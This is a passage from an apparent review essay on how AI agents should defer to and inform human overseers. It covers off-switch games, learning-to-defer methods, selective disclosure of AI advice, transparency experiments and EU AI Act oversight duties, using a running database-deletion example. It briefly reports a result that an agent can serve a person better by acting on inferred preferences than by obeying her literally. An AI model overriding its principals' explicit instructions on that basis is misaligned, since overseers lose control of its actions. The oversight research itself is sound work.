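The assumption that both sides know the game is the hardest to satisfy in the manager's case. In the File Deletion Game, the agent doesn't know which version the person has, but it knows for certain that she knows. If she might instead mix up the two versions, asking her about modern code would be worth +5/2 when she is right and −5/2 when she is mistaken, so the agent should ask only if it thinks she is more likely right than wrong. The agent would have to estimate that probability, as in the manager's case. Garber and colleagues also leave for later work the case where the two sides start from different probabilities.

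Research on less rational people has mostly concerned uncertainty about what they want. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a person signals her preferences to a robot, which uses them to estimate how much she values each outcome. If she is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those values. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) describes how a robot that is too sure of what an irrational person wants has less reason to let her stop it, but one that is too unsure asks so often that it is of little use.

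*The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews further limits, including a result by Milli and colleagues that an agent can serve an imperfect person better by acting on the preferences it infers than by obeying her literally. It concludes that the case for deference holds when an agent has good reason to be uncertain about its goal and has a correct model of the people it learns that goal from. A correct model of the manager would have to include what she has and hasn't read.

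Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the original off-switch results hold only if asking does not lower the payoff, which it usually does. Suppose that in the File Deletion Game the agent can tell the person whether the code is legacy or modern, but each question lowers the payoff by *c*. If *c* is below 1/2, the person should decide every case. If *c* is between 1/2 and 5/2, the agent should run legacy code without asking and consult her only about modern code. If *c* is above 5/2, the agent should never ask. As *c* rises, the agent first stops asking about the cases where a mistake lowers the payoff least.

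*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps, with an agent that learns when to act and when to ask. According to Tong, it accounts for the burden of interaction but gives both sides full information, so it does not address what the person might not know.

### Handing over cases that look alike

Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, study handoffs in the other direction, where a person decides whether to pass a decision to a machine that then acts without her review. They describe each case by a list of yes-or-no features. The person can observe some features and the machine others, possibly with some overlap. She cannot distinguish between cases that share all the features she sees, so those cases form one of her *categories*. The machine has its own categories, defined in the same way. Each case has a correct action, expressed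 as a number, and the loss is the squared distance between that number and the chosen one. The person is assumed to know, for each of her categories, whether she or the machine does better on average, and she hands over the categories where the machine does better.

One of their examples is a shopping agent, where the correct action is the highest price worth paying. The shopper knows how much she wants an item and how urgently, and the agent knows the market. Greenwood and colleagues doubt that either could fully explain its knowledge to the other. In a separate worked example, each side has four categories and all sixteen cases are equally likely. Its numbers can be read as prices:

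| What the person sees | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Need 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Need 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Need 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Need 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

When the person decides alone, she can only choose the average of her row. That is perfect for need 3 but gives a loss of 272 for each of the others. An agent built to do as well as possible on its own chooses the column averages, which are 14, 12, 40 and 10. She would hand every need except need 3 to this agent, and the average loss for the two of them would be 54.5.

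The agent's designer can do much better by noticing that the agent will never have to deal with need 3. Leaving that row out changes the column averages to about 5.3, 2.7, 40 and 0, and the loss for the pair falls to about 5.3. The new agent would do worse than the old one if it had to handle every purchase by itself, but it is the better partner because its design accounts for the fact that a handoff rules out need 3. The machine learns about the person's needs from a handoff, much as the person in the File Deletion Game learned about the code from a request.

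Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best machine for such a partnership is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast on every problem as the problems grow. They find fast methods for two kinds of problem. In the first, the correct action is the sum of a part that depends on what the person sees and a part that depends on what the machine sees, and the two sides' categories are statistically independent. In the second, one side has only a few features that the other lacks. These methods can still take a long time, because Greenwood and colleagues measure speed relative to the number of distinct cases, which doubles with every yes-or-no feature. Thirty such features give more than a billion cases.

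A designer could instead release a general-purpose machine, see where people use it, retrain it for those uses and repeat. Greenwood and colleagues show that this process always converges, but not necessarily to the best machine. In one example, the final machine does nearly the opposite of what the best one would do. In their simulations, which used linear relationships and independent features, the results came close to the best possible as the number of features grew.

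The model allows either a person or a machine to be the side that delegates. But Greenwood and colleagues point out that their results are about how to design the side that receives the decision, so if a machine delegated to a person, the results would be about how to train the person to work with the machine. To use the model to decide when to hand over a decision, an agent would have to know how well each person does, on average, in each kind of case the agent can distinguish. For the database manager, that average would combine the days when the administrator had phoned her with the days when he had not.

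## Learning from past decisions when information helps a person

An agent can estimate averages of this kind from records of past decisions. Machine learning researchers have studied this since 2017 under the name *learning to defer*. They train a model on cases where they know both the correct answer and what a person decided, and the model learns to leave to people the cases they handle better than it does.

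### Comparing the model with the person

Learning to defer grew out of rejection learning, in which a model can decline to answer at a fixed penalty and does so whenever its confidence is too low. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected that this ignores how well the next decision-maker will handle the case. In their example, a model that looks for melanoma is bad at recognising a form without pigment. Rejection learning would send those cases to a doctor, even if the doctor is worse than the model at recognising this form and the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

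Madras and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed penalty with the loss that the person's own decision would cause in each case. The two approaches give the same result if the person does equally well on every case. Real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate, so they tested the method on simulated decision-makers, one accurate, one biased and one inconsistent. They report that the method made the combined decisions more accurate, fairer or both.

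Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule. Let *x* be everything the model can observe about a case, *Y* the correct answer and *M* the person's answer. If all mistakes are equally bad, the model should defer when

max over *y* of P(*Y* = *y* | *x*) ≤ P(*M* = *Y* | *x*).

The left side is the chance that the model's best guess is correct, and the right side is the chance that the person is correct in cases that look like this one. To teach the model the rule, Mozannar and Sontag give it a "defer" output alongside the possible answers. Each training case strengthens the output for the correct answer, and cases that the person got right also strengthen "defer". With enough data and a flexible enough model, "defer" becomes the strongest output exactly when the rule requires it. For example, if the best answer is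 60 per cent likely to be correct and the person is 80 per cent likely to be correct, the two outputs settle at 0.33 and 0.44, so the model defers.

Training the model jointly to answer and to defer helps when the model is too simple to do well on every case, because training can then focus on the cases it will answer itself. The shopping agent likewise did better when its designer left out the purchases it would never handle.

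In both papers, the person may have side information. Mozannar and Sontag describe the "hard task" as identifying when to defer without access to that information. Their rule averages over whatever people knew in past cases with the same model inputs.

An agent that relies on this average can get fewer cases right than one that can tell which managers are informed. In the example invented earlier, the agent alone got 80 of 100 cases right, managers who had read the backup log got 95, and the other managers got 60. If 70 per cent of managers in the records had read the log, managers as a group were right in 84.5 per cent of cases, so the agent would learn to defer every time and would match that figure. It would get 90.5 per cent right if it could tell which managers had read the log and deferred only to them. If only half had read it, the agent would learn never to defer and would get 80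 per cent right, compared with 87.5 per cent if it could tell the managers apart.

The method allows a developer to include evidence about the person in *x*. If the server records who opened the log, the model could learn that managers who opened it decide better. But that record would not include the phone call from the administrator, and a manager can open the log without reading the line that matters.

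Learning to defer can also choose between people. Mao, Mohri and Zhong's *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how researchers extended the method from one expert to several, and to a population of experts. In the database example, a model trained on enough past cases would probably send questions about backups to the administrator, because he would have been right about them more often. It would not need to know what he had read that morning, as long as he usually reads the reports. But it would also keep sending him these questions in the week he came back from holiday, when he had read none of the reports.

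Madras and colleagues treat the person as a "fixed, unknown black-box" and suggest that data from many people may be good enough to predict someone new. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, point out that conditions may differ from those in the training data. For example, a hospital may suddenly have far more patients, which could affect a doctor's accuracy, or the doctor may have side information on a particular case.

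They leave the final decision to the person and use selected examples to teach that person where the AI is weak. In a question-answering experiment with online workers, about half of those who had this training correctly identified where the AI made errors, and their performance improved. This approach helps a manager who has had the phone call, because she can take it into account herself, but it helps much less if she doesn't know that the log contains warnings.

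### How the handoff itself affects the person

Learning to defer usually relies on decisions that people made while working alone. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether people still decide the same way when they know an AI has passed them a case.

The study used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, and the task was to say whether each one contained an animal. On the data used to design the system, a model got 97.2 per cent of pictures right and individual people got 96.1 per cent. Always choosing whichever of the two was right would have given 99.4 per cent. The system passed a picture to a person when the model's score fell in a range where the model was less reliable than people, which happened for about 1 per cent of pictures.

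In the experiment, 198 people each judged 80 pictures. The model had deferred on all of them, and Bondi and colleagues selected them so that its predictions were correct for exactly half. Each participant saw 20 pictures with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. Participants did not know that the model had deferred on every picture, including those without the notice.

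Even so, participants got 61.9 per cent right with the notice alone and 58.4 per cent with no message. Showing the prediction lowered their accuracy, which averaged 57.8 per cent across the conditions with a prediction and 60.2 per cent across those without one.

Showing the predictions did harm because people and the model tended to find the same pictures difficult. With no message, participants agreed with the model 69.6 per cent of the time when it was right and 44.9 per cent when it was wrong, so a correct prediction could change fewer answers than a wrong one. Compared with no message, seeing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on pictures the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong.

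An agent that defers because it may be mistaken is in a similar position. If it adds "this table is probably safe to delete" to its request, it gives the manager its opinion when that opinion is least reliable. The warnings in the log, by contrast, are evidence she can weigh for herself.

Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice made participants expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder, but they did not measure how long people took. They doubt that the same pattern would hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise, although two experts on the Serengeti pictures also did better with the notice. The session lasted about half an hour, whereas a manager who has seen the same notice every day for a year may no longer concentrate harder when it appears.

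For learning to defer, the result means that P(*M* = *Y* | *x*) depends partly on how the agent hands over the case. An estimate based on decisions people made alone may therefore be wrong. It would be safer to collect decisions from people who receive the same messages the agent will send.

### Estimating what information will do

Giacchetta and colleagues build the effect of information into the model. A person makes every decision, and a policy chooses whether to show them something extra, such as an AI's prediction. They call this *selective disclosure*. Let *r*₀(*x*) be the average loss when people decide a case like *x* without the extra information, and *r*₁(*x*) the average loss when they have it. The value of the information is the difference:

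VoI(*x*) = *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*).

If every mistake has a loss of 1, these losses are error rates. Suppose people misjudge a certain kind of email 30 per cent of the time without help and 10 per cent with it. The help is worth 0.2. If help instead raises their error rate from 10 to 15 per cent, it is worth −0.05. For Howard's ideal decision-maker, the value could not be negative.

The policy also has a budget, the largest share of cases in which it may show the information. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the best policy shows the information in the cases with the highest VoI first, and stops when it reaches the budget or the VoI falls to zero. With a budget of 30 per cent, it shows the information in the top 30 per cent of cases, or in only the top 20 per cent if the information helps in no others.

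The difficulty is that nobody can observe both losses for the same decision. A manager who has read the warnings cannot go back and decide as though she hadn't. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore treat disclosure like a treatment in a medical trial, and compare people who saw the information with others who did not. They need five assumptions for this, each of which could fail in a company like the manager's:

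| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unconfoundedness | Among cases with the same *x*, who gets the information is unrelated to how well they would decide | The more careful managers are the ones who open the log |
| Overlap | For every kind of case, some people get the information and some do not | The company always attaches warnings to requests about large tables |
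| Consistency | The result on record is the one that this form of disclosure produces | Some managers in the "informed" group received only a summary |
| No interference | A decision depends only on what that person saw on that occasion | A manager remembers a warning from the previous request |
| Exchangeability | Both groups come from the same population of decision-makers | Administrators see the log and managers do not |

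A company could satisfy most of these conditions by attaching the warnings to a random half of its requests. But it would be knowingly withholding warnings from people about to approve deletions, so it would have to run the trial on harmless requests or in a simulation.

With suitable data, one can train a model of each group's errors and subtract one prediction from the other. Giacchetta and colleagues refine this by estimating error rates separately for each possible correct answer. Suppose an email has a 60 per cent chance of being fraudulent. Without help, people miss 40 per cent of such frauds and wrongly reject 10 per cent of similar legitimate emails, so *r*₀ is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28. If help changes these rates to 20 and 15 per cent, *r*₁ is 0.18. Help therefore lowers the chance of error by 0.10, even though it makes people worse at recognising legitimate emails.

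A policy that relies on estimates can do worse than one that never shows information, because it may show information where the estimates wrongly predict a benefit. Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on how many mistakes this can add. For example, if the policy shows information in a quarter of cases, its threshold is 0.05, and its estimates have a root-mean-square error of 0.1, it can add at most 3.75 mistakes per 100 cases.

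### Emails and distorted pictures

Giacchetta and colleagues tested their policy on two sets of real decisions. In the first, 300 people had each judged whether 20 emails were fraudulent or legitimate, and a random half of them could see an AI's prediction. In the second, people had sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". The extra information here was a list of likely categories, usually short, built so that about 95 per cent of lists would contain the right answer.

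| Share of decisions that were correct | Emails | Pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never show the information | 79% | 77% |
| Always show it | 76% | 85% |
| Learned policy at its best budget | 81% | 86% |

The policy did best with a budget of 30 per cent for emails and 90 per cent for pictures. Always showing the AI's prediction made people worse at judging emails, so it mattered when the prediction was shown. For pictures, almost any list helped, so withholding some had little benefit. The policy's main advantage was doing slightly better than full disclosure with a budget of only 70 per cent.

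The improvements over the better simple policy are small. The test sets contained 200 emails and 241 pictures, so a gain of two percentage points on emails is about four emails, and a gain of one point on pictures is two or three pictures. These gains also come from the best of the nine budgets that Giacchetta and colleagues tried. With larger budgets, the email policy did slightly worse than showing nothing.

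The two groups who judged the pictures came from separate studies, so the exchangeability assumption may not hold. Giacchetta and colleagues checked it using cases in the second study where the list contained all 16 categories and so gave participants no information. Participants got 77.1 per cent of those right, close to the 76.5 per cent that the first study's participants got on the same pictures without a list.

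### Why the agent's uncertainty is a poor guide

Giacchetta and colleagues compared their policy with a simpler one that shows information when a model's uncertainty about the correct answer is highest. On emails, the simpler policy never did better than showing nothing, and it did worse as its budget grew. On pictures, it matched the learned policy only at budgets of 80 per cent or more, which left little room for the two policies to differ.

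They say this is because uncertainty measures how hard a case is, not how much the information would help. Suppose people misjudge one kind of email 45 per cent of the time with or without the AI's prediction, and another kind 30 per cent of the time without it and 10 per cent with it. If the model is also more uncertain about the first kind, the simpler policy will use its budget on emails where the prediction makes no difference. Uncertainty is also never negative, so this policy cannot identify cases where the prediction would mislead people, and it always uses its whole budget.

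The same mistake could be worse in the database example. If the agent were certain that the backup was incomplete, it would have no uncertainty left to trigger a message to the manager. But the warnings would be most useful to her then, because she still believes the backup is complete.

### Information that people did not ask for

Giacchetta and colleagues also ran two new experiments with 545 participants in total, one on emails and one on pictures. Each participant classified 20 items. Some decided when to ask for the AI's help, up to a limit of either 6 or 14 items. For the others, the policy determined when the help was shown.

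Participants whose help came from the policy got 80 per cent right on pictures, and those who chose for themselves got 77 per cent, a statistically significant difference. On emails, the two groups got 82 and 83 per cent, which was not a significant difference.

With a limit of 14, the policy gave help with 14 pictures, while participants asked for help with about 6 on average. The result for pictures therefore does not show that the policy was better at choosing which ones to help with. Participants may have held back because the five most accurate won a bonus, and ties went to those who had asked for less help. A manager who can ask for more information but has little time might hold back for similar reasons.

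On emails, people followed advice less often when they had not asked for it. Among emails where the policy would show a prediction, participants followed it 85 per cent of the time when they received it unasked and 96 per cent when they had requested it. On pictures the rates were 91 and 93 per cent, and the difference was not significant. People who ask for help are probably unsure and ready to accept it, so the gap on emails may not come entirely from a dislike of unrequested advice. Giacchetta and colleagues calculated that participants would have got 85 per cent of emails right instead of 82 if the AI's answer had replaced theirs whenever the policy showed it.

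Participants under the policy had a better sense of when they were right. On a seven-point scale, they were 0.71 points more confident in their correct judgements of emails than in their incorrect ones. The difference was 0.43 points for participants who chose their own help.

When the policy gave participants no help, they also saw a message saying the AI had determined that "assistance is not required". This could mislead them, because the policy also withholds a prediction when it expects the prediction to do harm. Bondi and colleagues' results suggest that such a message could itself change people's answers, and these experiments did not separate the message's effect from that of the missing help. Similarly, if an agent stays silent about a backup, the manager may think it found nothing wrong.

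### From an average to one person

Selective disclosure comes closer to the manager's problem than learning to defer, because it estimates how a fact will affect a decision. But its VoI is an average over everyone who might make that decision. Suppose the backup warnings cut the error rate from 40 to 10 per cent among managers who know nothing of the problem. Among managers who have heard that the administrator reran the failed backups, the outdated warnings cause doubt and raise the error rate from 5 to 15 per cent. If the two groups are equally large, the average VoI is 0.10 and the policy shows everyone the warnings. If 80 per cent of managers have heard from the administrator, the average is −0.02 and the policy shows the warnings to nobody, including the managers they would help.

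The policy also shows either all of the information or none of it, and Giacchetta and colleagues leave the question of which parts to show for later work. The database agent could not avoid choosing what to show, because its log is so long.

The training data must also include the right answers. Someone can find out whether an email was fraudulent, but after most deletions nobody finds out whether the backup was complete. If the company recorded every deletion without a complaint as a correct decision, the policy would learn to treat lucky approvals as good ones. The right answer for the manager also depends on what the old orders are worth to the company, which may differ for the next table.

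In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) address the first of these limits by learning a separate policy for each person. Their tool, Modiste, starts with no information about the person. For each case it chooses a form of support, such as no help or a model's prediction, observes the result and gradually favours whatever reduces that person's errors on similar cases. This is a *contextual bandit* method, which balances using the support that has worked best so far against trying the alternatives. In simulations, Bhatt and colleagues identified the patterns of expertise for which personal policies do better than a single shared policy. They also report experiments in which real users benefited.

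Over many requests, a tool like this could learn that the manager makes better decisions about backups when she sees an extract from the log. It could not learn that the administrator phoned her this afternoon, because her earlier decisions contain no information about the call. The tool also needs to find out whether each decision was right, and it may have to let her make some poor ones before it learns which support she needs.

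Noti and Chen's *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2023), which Giacchetta and colleagues review, tests a policy that uses evidence from the decision at hand to choose when to give advice. People first estimated the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The policy then showed them an algorithm's score only if it predicted that the score would be more accurate than their estimate. In a large experiment, people made better predictions under this policy than when they always saw the score.

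An agent could do the same with the manager by asking how likely she thinks it is that the backup is incomplete before telling her about the warnings. If the company had records of similar requests, the agent could look up how often managers who said 5 per cent were right when there were such warnings. This would give it a rough estimate of *q*, the probability that she knows something it doesn't, but it would still need her reasons to tell whether her answer came from a phone call or from habit.

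## What supervisors of human-agent teams need to know

Records of past decisions show how often people were right, but not what they needed to know. To find that out, human-factors researchers study the job itself, then design displays that provide the information it requires. Much of their research concerns people who supervise drones, ground robots or power stations, often several machines at a time.

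### Finding out what a job requires

One method is *task analysis*, in which a researcher lists the supervisor's goals, the decisions each goal involves and the information each decision depends on. The database manager wants to cut storage costs without losing records. Her decision about the old orders depends on whether anyone will need them and whether a complete copy exists. A task analysis could therefore have shown, long before the agent asked for permission, that she would need to know the state of the latest backup.

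Researchers also interview people who do the job, because those people know about exceptions that the manuals leave out. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) suggest in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* combining their list of requirements with an earlier interview guide, whose leading questions help engineers find out what a system must do. But an interview reveals only what people think to mention, so a manager who has never had a backup fail may not bring up backups.

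Researchers can test whether the information on the list helps by showing people different versions of a display and comparing how well they understand the situation and how well they decide.

### Three levels of agent transparency

Many of these experiments use a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues developed for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). The model lists what an agent's display should show to support each of the three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating).

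One example is IMPACT, a US military project in which one person supervises several unmanned vehicles of different kinds. The supervisor chooses a "play", a ready-made manoeuvre, and a software agent plans which vehicles will carry it out and how. Suppose someone reports an intruder at the edge of a base at night, and the agent proposes sending a drone from the far side although a ground vehicle is much closer.

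| Level | What the display shows | In this case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. State and plan | The agent's goals, current status and proposed actions | The drone's route, fuel and current task |
| 2. Reasoning | Why the agent chose this plan and what limited its choice | The ground vehicle has no night camera |
| 3. Expected outcome | Predicted results, the chance of success and the uncertainty | The drone should arrive in four minutes, but the weather report is three hours old |

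A display can show much of this without words. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal in which vehicles that could arrive sooner have larger icons, and vehicles better suited to the task have more solid ones. The ground vehicle's icon would then be large but faint, so the supervisor could see at a glance why the agent passed over it.

Supervisors do not always need all three levels. If they have only a few seconds, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough. Chen and colleagues want the display to help supervisors accept an agent's correct proposals and reject its wrong ones, rather than to make them trust the agent more. If the display shows that an agent is unreliable, it should lower supervisors' trust in that agent.

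Showing the agent's reasoning can also help the supervisor use side information. If she knows that floodlights cover that part of the fence, she can send the ground vehicle after all. Without the explanation, she might not have realised that the floodlights mattered. The agent can help her in this way without knowing about the floodlights, or that she knows about them.

The opposite case is harder. The database agent's reasons for deleting the table were that no program had read it for four months and a backup existed. If the agent had not connected the warnings in the log with the deletion, it could have shown the manager all its reasoning without mentioning the warnings.

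### What the experiments found

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. They searched for papers published between January 2000 and January 2021 and found 17 that met their criteria, the oldest from 2014. About half concerned military tasks. The results varied with the supervisor's task:

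| Supervisor's task | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responding to an agent's proposals | 6 | One study measured it, and its two measures disagreed | No change | Usually better at telling good proposals from bad ones; mixed effects on speed |
| Supervising and stepping in when necessary | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower, but higher in one study | Mostly better, but worse in one experiment |
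| Watching only | 6 | Better in one study, otherwise unchanged | Higher in one study, lower in another, otherwise unchanged | One study measured it and found no change |

Overall, transparency seemed to help people who had something to decide or do, usually without adding to their workload. But the evidence is limited. Twelve of the 17 studies tested people who were not experts in the task, typically students or members of the public, and the number of participants ranged from 10 to 176.

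The first row is closest to the manager's situation, since she too has to approve or reject a proposal. In those studies, people often judged proposals better when they could see more of the agent's reasoning. Only one of the studies measured whether people understood the situation better, so there is little evidence about that.

That study measured awareness with SAGAT, which tests people with questions about the situation, and SART, in which they rate their own awareness. Greater transparency improved the SAGAT results but not the SART ratings. van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

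Better-informed people may also check less for themselves. In one study, airline pilots acting as ground operators had to judge whether an automated planner's suggested diversions were valid, and they verified the plans less often when the planner was more transparent. The display may have already answered their questions, or a convincing explanation may have made them less careful, and the number of checks alone doesn't show which.

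The clearest conflict comes from three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear power plant operators. In the first two, the display showed what each piece of automated equipment was doing, next to that equipment. Operators responded faster, noticed more problems, and had a lower workload. In the second experiment, spoken messages explaining what had failed and why also improved operators' self-rated awareness.

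In the third experiment, an agent ran the whole plant during a start-up, and some operators had separate displays showing its activities. These operators noticed fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks than operators without the displays. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to monitor the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

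Later work mostly supports the review's conclusions. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants with a more transparent display used automated advice more accurately, made correct decisions faster and felt less workload. The paper cites another review, by Sargent and colleagues, as finding that transparency can improve accuracy. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes the same general pattern but notes exceptions. Some studies found no benefit, and in one case people used the advice less accurately because they became more inclined to agree with it.

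### When more information makes decisions worse

In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe two experiments in which extra detail did harm. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks. An agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a change of route, and participants decided whether to accept it. One group received only the recommendation. A second also received the reason, such as "Dense fog ahead". A third also received the reason and how old the information was, such as "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

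In the first experiment, participants had information about the original route but not the proposed one. Those who received the reason for RoboLeader's recommendation chose better routes and were less likely to accept its advice uncritically than those who received only the recommendation. Participants who also saw the age of the report did about as badly as those who received no reason, although they reported more trust in the agent than those who saw the reason alone.

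A report's age is relevant, and the 2014 model includes a recommendation to warn supervisors that an old weather report may no longer be accurate. But Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest that participants found the age hard to interpret. A busy person may struggle to tell whether fog reported an hour ago has lifted, spread or stayed where it was.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the explanations no longer gave a clear benefit. They seemed to harm people who described themselves as prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else. The same message about fog therefore appears to be more useful to people who cannot see the alternative route. This compares two separate experiments, so it is suggestive at best. Still, the researchers concluded that an agent might do better to adjust its explanations to the person and to what that person knows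 about the surroundings.

Results also conflict on whether to show an agent's uncertainty. In one experiment, people watched for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Adding the robot's predictions to its display helped them understand its reasons and anticipate its actions, but adding its uncertainty didn't help further. In a study connected with IMPACT, students reviewing plans for unmanned vehicles performed best with the display that included uncertainty, though they took longer to respond. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, showing people how confident the automation was did not improve accuracy.

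Supervising several machines leaves less time for any of this. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) cites simulated surveillance missions in which one operator controlled four vehicles. The operator's workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission, particularly when the task required communication. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (Midwood, 2026) suggests that a pilot in combat may find the recommendation, the reason, the confidence and the next action more useful than an exhaustive explanation.

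### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, to meet some of these information needs. Providers must supply such a system in a form that enables its overseers to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, and override the output or stop the system. It must also enable overseers to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output.

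These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). An agent that tidies a company's database would probably not count as high-risk, so the manager might never benefit from these duties.

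Even where Article 14 applies, it mostly expects overseers to understand the system. The NATO account of an informed choice also requires them to understand the situation, which for the manager includes the state of the backup. Article 14 requires that overseers be *enabled* to understand, as appropriate and proportionate, so a provider could meet this duty with clear instructions, a good display and a stop button. The article does not require the system to check, before a particular decision, whether the overseer has understood. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but they mostly do this before any particular decision arises.

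### Noticing that a supervisor has ignored something

Engineering requirements for robots have a similar gap. Mavridou and colleagues collected 361 requirements for teams of people and robots from 14 standards, technical reports and papers. Thirty-five were about showing people the robot's status and 49 were about supporting decisions, but only nine were about monitoring the person's performance. In a second collection of 448 requirements from 19 other sources, 15 were about monitoring the person. The sources were in English and mostly Western, and they covered robots, so requirements for software agents may differ.

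Mavridou and colleagues interviewed five specialists, who all considered monitoring people essential but difficult. A system can measure someone's physical performance, but it is harder to find out what they intend or understand. The taxonomy illustrates this difficulty. According to its explanation of the category, a robot must monitor its teammates' situation awareness so that this awareness can be improved. But the example requirement covers only their "actions and performance", which are much easier to observe.

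One requirement, in a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, does depend on what a person has taken in. It says that adaptive automation should be introduced when the user "ignores a critical amount of information". Adaptive automation changes who does what, or how a system presents information, as conditions change.

To meet this requirement, a system would first have to identify which information is critical. Counting unread messages would not be enough, because a supervisor can safely ignore ten routine updates but not a warning that a drone is about to run out of fuel. Which information is critical also depends on the decision. The fuel level is critical if the supervisor is about to send the drone across the base, but much less so if she is about to land it.

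The system would have to tell whether the manager had ignored the information or didn't need it. Suppose the database agent attaches the backup warnings to its request, and she approves it after five seconds without opening them. The agent can't tell whether she was careless or already knew about the warnings from the administrator's phone call.

The requirement also covers only information the system has made available. In the original example, the agent never showed the manager the warnings, so she didn't ignore anything. Even a system that detected every ignored message would not have flagged her approval.

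Finally, the system needs a suitable response. If a supervisor misses a message because she is overloaded, taking over some of her routine work may help. But taking over the decision itself would be a mistake if she skipped the message because she knew better. The database agent could instead delay the deletion and ask her one question about the backup, which would do little harm if she was already well informed.

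### Keeping track of what one supervisor knows

What a supervisor knows may go out of date in minutes, even if the list of what supervisors need to know can stay the same for months. Suppose the person supervising the drones checked one drone's fuel gauge ten minutes ago and saw that the tank was half full. The drone has since flown into a strong headwind, and its tank is nearly empty. Fuel is on the list, the display shows the level, and a record shows that she looked at it, but she now wrongly believes that the drone has plenty of fuel. To notice this, an agent would have to remember what she saw, track what has changed since, and work out whether she could have learned of the change in some other way.

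*Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) cites research indicating that agents need to maintain a model of their human teammates' state to do their own work. The paper lists how team members, human or artificial, perceive one another's goals, beliefs and preferences as one of four core problems for the field, and treats it as still unsolved.

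Sensors may help with part of this judgement. Midwood proposes a computer model of each pilot that would use physiological and behavioural data to estimate states such as fatigue and workload, with a measure of uncertainty. He warns that signals such as heart rate, brain activity and eye movements are indirect, because different processes can produce the same reading. Such a model might warn that a pilot is overloaded and likely to miss a message. Identifying which message the pilot had missed, or finding a false belief in someone who was rested and calm, would be much harder.

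Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues extended the transparency model so that people and the agent share their goals, reasoning and expectations with each other. Their supply robot already displayed its estimate of what the soldiers around it were doing, so the soldiers could see whether it was wrong. The researchers planned to add controls for giving the robot input, such as a change in its priorities. For the IMPACT experiments, they suggested a chat box, which would require either extensive training for the supervisor or an agent that was good at interpreting ordinary language. Current language models make the second option much more practical than it was in 2018.

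An agent that can write could extend this idea to what it believes a person knows. The database agent might tell the manager, "I'm assuming you haven't seen last night's backup warnings." She could correct the agent if the administrator had already phoned her about them, and otherwise she would learn that there were warnings.

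## Experiments in which an agent allocates decisions between itself and people

In most of the transparency experiments, researchers fixed the division of work in advance. The agent proposed and the supervisor approved, or the agent acted and the supervisor watched. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and Delft University of Technology have built agents that divide the work themselves, keeping some decisions and passing others to a person. The database agent does the same when it chooses to ask the manager about the old orders. The Dutch experiments concern moral decisions, such as which patient gets the last hospital bed, because the researchers want a person to be accountable for those.

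### Four ways to divide moral decisions

The researchers describe the possible arrangements as *team design patterns*. A pattern is a reusable description of who does the work, who watches, who decides and what makes them change places. As examples, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*, set out four patterns for moral decisions:

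| Pattern | What the person does | What the agent does when a moral decision comes up | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Watches all the agent's work and steps in | Stops and lets the person decide | The person has too much to watch, or too little to do, and misses the decision |
| Supported | Watches only for moral decisions and steps in | Stops and explains the situation | The explanation biases the person |
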